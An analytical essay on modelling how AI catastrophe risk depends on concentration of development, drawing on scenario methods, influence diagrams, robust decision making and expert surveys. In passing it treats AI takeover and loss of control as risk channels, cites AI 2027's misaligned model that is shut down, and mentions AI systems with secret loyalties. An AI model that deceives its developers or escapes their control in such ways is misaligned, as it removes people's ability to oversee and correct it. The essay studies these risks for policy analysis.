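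Whether the model's risk is lowest at an intermediate level of concentration depends on how concentration is measured. When it is measured by the number of equal actors, risk is lowest at four and rises on either side. But if there are always four actors and concentration is measured by the leader's share, the total hazard rises steadily from 0.155 to 0.29 as that share grows from 25% to 70%, so more equality is always safer by this measure.

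The war term depends on the number of rival states, which a merger between two American companies would not change.

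## Building scenarios when the relation changes direction

Planners often map an uncertain future by choosing two uncertainties, giving each two values and writing a story for each combination. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, uses two such uncertainties. AI progress is either fast or gradual, and development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several competing ones. CFG wants to show which policy problems follow from which assumptions about progress and power, and two values for each uncertainty are enough for that.

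Two scenarios, one with concentrated power and one with dispersed power, are not enough to show whether risk changes direction between the extremes. In the earlier example that added seizure of power, racing, misuse and war, the probability of catastrophe was 27% with one actor and 23% with ten. A planner who looked only at those two cases would conclude that spreading power helps slightly. Drawing a straight line between them, the planner would guess 27% for two actors and 25% for five, but the probabilities in the model are 32% for two and 17% for five.

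Three levels can reveal one change of direction, but revealing two takes at least four. Their spacing also matters. With one, four, seven and ten actors, the probabilities are 27%, 19%, 19% and 23%, and the peak at two actors does not appear. With one, two, five and ten actors, both the peak and the valley appear. Levels should be closest together where an effect starts or stops, such as when a first rival arrives.

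A procedure that can detect a change of direction might go as follows.

1. Choose the measure of concentration that the decision would affect. For a merger this is the number of developers, and for a ban on open weights it is the number of people who can use the models.
2. Set at least four or five levels of it.
3. Draw a diagram of the causes that lead from concentration to catastrophe.
4. Estimate the risk from each channel at each level, for both easy and hard alignment.
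5. Add the risk of moving from one level to another.
6. Vary the uncertain numbers and see whether the peaks and valleys survive.
7. Look for policies that do fairly well in all the cases.

### Drawing the causes

An influence diagram has a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a large one for catastrophic risks from AI. It extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, which laid out the main disagreements in the field, and implements the result in software that accepts probability estimates. The model covers how advanced AI might arrive, whether its capabilities would jump suddenly, what safety research could achieve and how people might lose control. Anyone using it to study concentration would have to add nodes for the number of developers and for routes to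 catastrophe such as war between states.

An arrow in such a diagram may mean only that knowing one quantity changes the estimate of another. This is fine for forecasting but can mislead someone making a decision. If governments merge their AI projects mainly when they fear a war, mergers and wars will occur together even if no merger has ever caused a war. To find out what a merger would do, the analyst needs arrows that stand for causes, and has to compare worlds with and without a merger in which governments are equally afraid of war.

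The diagram also shows which estimates have to be conditional on other factors. Racing and loss of control, for example, both depend on alignment difficulty. But estimating seven channels at five levels, for each of three degrees of alignment difficulty, requires 105 answers from each expert. If alignment difficulty matters much for only two of the channels, 55 are enough.

### Combining many conditions

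Morphological analysis allows more dimensions than the four-box grid. It lists the important dimensions of a problem, gives each several possible conditions and discards combinations that contradict themselves. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied it to advanced AI with 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, race dynamics and governance. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which makes $4^4 \times 3^{10}$, or about 15 million, combinations.

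Kilian and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and others. They received 42 sets of ratings for the impact of each condition and 79 for its likelihood. One of their dimensions is similar to concentration of power.

| Who has advanced AI | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, through open-source networks | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Leading companies in several countries | 0.56 | 0.66 |
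| One laboratory or government programme | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The impact rating rises steadily with concentration. Multiplying impact by likelihood gives 0.20, 0.37 and 0.29, but these products don't show that risk follows an inverted U. The likelihood column rates how probable each arrangement is, whereas a risk curve plots the probability of catastrophe once that arrangement exists. The middle row scores highest mainly because respondents thought it the most likely. Respondents rated each condition independently, and the likelihoods add up to 153%, so they can't be probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes.

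Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair of conditions by averaging their separate ratings, which rules out any interaction between them. A single laboratory combined with an arms race has an impact score of 0.805, and open access combined with an arms race has 0.63. With international cooperation instead of an arms race, the scores are 0.44 and 0.265. The gap between a single laboratory and open access is 0.175 in both cases, and it would be the same with any other condition. If centralised AI were dangerous mainly during an arms race, experts would have to rate the pairs directly for the scores to show it.

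A clustering algorithm sorted the scores from lowest to highest into four groups, and each group became a final scenario. "Balancing Act" has weak AI, open access and more than forty years before advanced AI arrives. "Emergence" has sudden progress, a centralised project, an arms race and less than twenty years. These two scenarios differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of concentration. Two more scenarios would help, one in which a centralised project advances slowly under strong governance and one in which powerful AI arrives suddenly and spreads to everyone.

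### Modeling the path

A scenario that starts with five well-established AI powers leaves out how the world got there. Suppose the hazards in the earlier example build up evenly over fifty years, and a monopoly breaks down as rivals appear one at a time. The world spends ten years with two actors, ten with three, ten with four and the last twenty with five. The total hazard is

$$\frac{10(0.39) + 10(0.26) + 10(0.205) + 20(0.19)}{50} \approx 0.247,$$

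which gives a 22% probability of catastrophe. An immediate jump to five actors would have given 17%, and keeping the monopoly 27%. The slow path is still better than the monopoly, but only if the world completes it. If it got stuck at two actors for the whole fifty years, the probability would be 32%. A government that expected more than about a 53% chance of getting stuck there would do better to keep the monopoly.

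### Policies that do fairly well in several futures

Nobody knows the coefficients in these models, but analysts can still choose a policy using robust decision making. They test each policy in many possible futures and look for one that never fails badly, instead of finding the best policy for a single best guess. They can measure failure by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same future.

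The table below applies this to the earlier example and two variations on it. In the "hard alignment" future, each actor adds a hazard of 0.08 instead of 0.02. In the "easy coups" future, the seizure hazard is twice as large. Regret is in percentage points.

| Actors | Original example | Hard alignment | Easy coups | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 46% | 24 |
| 2 | 32% | 40% | 42% | 20 |
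| 3 | 23% | 36% | 30% | 8 |
| 4 | 19% | 36% | 24% | 4 |
| 5 | 17% | 39% | 22% | 7 |
| 10 | 23% | 58% | 25% | 26 |

In each of the three futures, having four actors is worse than the best arrangement, but by no more than about four points. A government that was sure alignment is hard would choose one actor, and a government that was sure it isn't would choose five. An unsure government might reasonably choose four.

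The choice with the smallest regret depends on which futures the analyst includes. If we add a fourth future in which each actor contributes a hazard of 0.20, that choice becomes three actors. Robust decision making therefore still requires judging which futures are plausible enough to plan for.

Safeguards that remove two-thirds of the seizure hazard, like those considered earlier, would lower the risk in all three futures, whatever the number of actors. With four actors, the risk would fall from 19% to 14% in the original example, from 36% to 33% if alignment is hard, and from 24% to 16% if coups are easy.

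### One western project or several

The question of whether there should be a single western AGI project is a good test of the procedure. In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson draw a causal chart in which centralising changes racing, information security and the concentration of power, and those three affect four outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect of centralising | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
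| AI takeover | Up or down | Whether racing with China gets worse, and how harmful racing between western projects would have been |
| The US reaches AGI before China | More or less likely | How much each country speeds up or slows down, and how secure the project is |
| Dangerous technology spreads | Down, by a little or a lot | How many weak points the project has, and how hard thieves try |
| Abuse of concentrated power | Up, by a little or a lot | How well the project is designed |

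The chart compares one project with several, so it treats two projects and ten alike. But the market may be heading toward two or three. Forethought argues that rising training costs don't make a single project inevitable, because economies of scale favor fewer projects but not necessarily just one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also exert control over projects through contracts and partnerships, without merging them. A decision-maker would therefore want to know the risks with two or three projects, which the chart doesn't show.

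A government could centralise AI development either by merging all the projects or by closing all but the leading one. A merger would pool everyone's computing power and might speed up development, whereas closures alone would not.

The note lists several ways Forethought's tentative verdict against centralising could be wrong. For example, good enough security might require a centralised project, regulation might fail to restrain racing between western companies, or China might speed up less than the United States. Forethought also says that the risk of AI takeover might outweigh the risk from concentrated power, though it doubts this and has not modelled it.

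A simple model shows what that last point depends on. Suppose centralising would cut the risk of AI takeover by a quarter. It would also raise the risk of a lasting dictatorship from 2% to 8%, but only in worlds where people keep control of AI, since a dictator needs AI systems that obey him. If $p$ is the probability of takeover with several projects, the total risks are

$$\text{several: } p + 0.02(1-p), \qquad \text{one: } 0.75p + 0.08(1-0.75p).$$

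The two totals are equal when $p$ is about 21%. At 8%, which is consistent with Forethought's estimate of under 10%, the total is 9.8% with several projects and 13.5% with one. At 50%, it is 51% with several projects and about 43% with one. Two people could therefore agree about all the effects of a merger and still disagree about whether to merge, because they disagree about $p$. But that disagreement matters only if centralising reduces the risk of takeover. If it instead raised that risk by provoking China into a faster race, several projects would be better whatever $p$ is.

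Readers of the note have raised this objection about takeover risk, among others. Another is that alignment may be a weakest-link problem, in which case every additional project adds risk. Hadshar and Davidson's discussion of racing covers only part of this objection, because each project could still make a mistake even if none were racing.

Another objection is about when to compare the projects' security. Suppose a merged project would reach some dangerous capability in two years and separate projects in three. Comparing them after two years would mean comparing a dangerous model in a secure facility with less capable models in less secure ones. It seems fairer to compare them when they reach the same capability, which gives the separate projects an extra year to improve their security.

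People disagree about how fast a merged project would be. The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a fast central effort, but the government started it rather than merging existing projects, since hardly anyone in the west had been working on a bomb before it began. Some people blame the slow progress of nuclear fusion on concentrating funding in one design, while others reply that fusion became centralised because it was difficult and expensive.

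A government might also put the wrong people in charge of a central project, which is a serious problem for any comparison between an ideal project and today's companies. Forethought notes that if one arrangement would work well, the other probably would too, because both depend on the US government doing its job well, either by running one project or by regulating several. Scenarios should therefore compare a well-run project with well-regulated companies, and a badly run project with badly regulated companies.

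The note recommends work that would help either way, such as reliable methods for ensuring that AI systems have no secret loyalties, and research into better information security. Most of the objections don't undermine these recommendations, because they don't depend on whether any uncertain arrow in the chart is positive or negative.

### How published scenarios treat concentration

The best-known AI scenarios mostly vary something other than concentration. AI 2027, which Buterin criticised, has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Both begin with one company, OpenBrain, dominating American AI, a small committee in charge of its project, and China a few months behind. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. Comparing the two endings can show the value of caution when power is already highly concentrated, but it can't show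 whether more companies would have made the outcome better or worse.

AI 2027 aims for predictive accuracy, but a note in it explains that one of its two endings was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The two endings are therefore not necessarily equally likely.

AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds an intermediate level. OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. This is closer to the American industry at the start of 2026, and it puts several advanced AI systems in the world at once. However, the scenario also departs from the part of AI 2027 in which OpenBrain finds and shuts down its misaligned model. Because the scenario makes both changes at once, a reader can't tell which one caused a different outcome. A set of scenarios designed to study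 concentration would tell the story with one, two, three and six companies, and would change the rest of the plot only where the number of companies required it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the most concentrated case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The project decides whom its AI systems obey. If those systems then very quickly improve themselves to superintelligence, the project may become so much stronger than everyone else that it can dictate what happens next. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to reach this position, because its own government could watch it and take it over.

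For that scenario, Forethought prefers a coalition of democratic countries to a single government. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. Replacing a sole ruler with a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, and extending representation to all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. But a coalition might be harder for outsiders to restrain, since it would have more military power than any one member and could include the whole supply chain for advanced chips. Excluded countries might respond to the prospect of a world government by stealing models, cutting corners on safety or attacking. Forethought therefore wants them to receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

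The coalition's design matters too. If each country had one vote, a citizen of any of about 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. Forethought suggests fixed, weighted votes under an interim agreement that members would later renegotiate. It argues that the possibility of world government makes these features more attractive, but leaves open whether they are best overall.

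A scenario should record how many governments or people share control as well as the number of projects, because the number of projects alone does not distinguish such a coalition from a lone chief executive.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year. The plan combines dispersed control of development with a common rule limiting its speed, features that a two-value grid tends to separate. On CFG's axes it would count as gradual and decentralised, but so would a world in which AI progress simply stalled. The two could differ greatly in risk, because companies under the plan might be able to speed up again if the agreement collapsed.

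### What a survey of experts can supply

Step four of the procedure requires numbers, which usually come from expert judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study. In this type of survey, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk within their expertise.

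| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm in five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts took both risks seriously, although the two support opposite sides of the debate about concentration. They expected mitigations to reduce the risk from competition more than the risk from power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues point out that larger risks may show larger reductions because they have further to fall, but that can't explain this difference, since the estimated risk from competition started lower and fell more. One expert considered power centralisation especially persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The difference is only suggestive, though, because the survey described mitigations very briefly and experts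 may have imagined different policies.

The study doesn't show how risk varies with concentration, because its two scenarios differ in how much governments and organisations do about AI risks, and neither specifies how many developers or AI powers there are. "Power centralisation" also covers the unfair distribution of benefits, so the 18% is not the probability of a coup. A harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something like democracy. Most such harms would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

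The study's figures also shouldn't be put into the formula for adding hazards. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading, because they didn't ask for a joint probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. The categories overlap as well. An AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

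A Delphi study could supply the estimates the procedure needs by asking conditional questions. Experts would estimate the risk of a lasting dictatorship if there were one AI developer, then two, then five, with everything else as similar as possible. The same experts should answer for every number of developers. In the existing study, the 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, far wider than the five-point rise between one actor and two in the worked example. If a different panel answered for each number, a rise of that size would be indistinguishable from noise. An expert who is too pessimistic will probably be too pessimistic in every case, so the differences between that expert's answers may still be informative.

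Analysts should also look at each expert's curve before averaging. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 20%, 40% and 20% for one, three and ten actors, and another puts it at 30%, 10% and 30%. Their average is 25% at every level, which would suggest that concentration doesn't matter, even though both experts think it matters a great deal.

Even an interval around a panel's average mainly shows how much the answer depends on which experts took part, and is little evidence of whether they are right. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction, and there are no past AI dictatorships from which to estimate a base rate.

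Analysts can test some of the arrows in a causal diagram by asking experts for forecasts. Experts could forecast whether China would pool its computing power within a year of an American merger, whether attempts to steal model weights would increase, and whether the American lead would grow. If the merger went ahead, analysts could check these forecasts long before any catastrophe and then give more weight to the experts who had been right.
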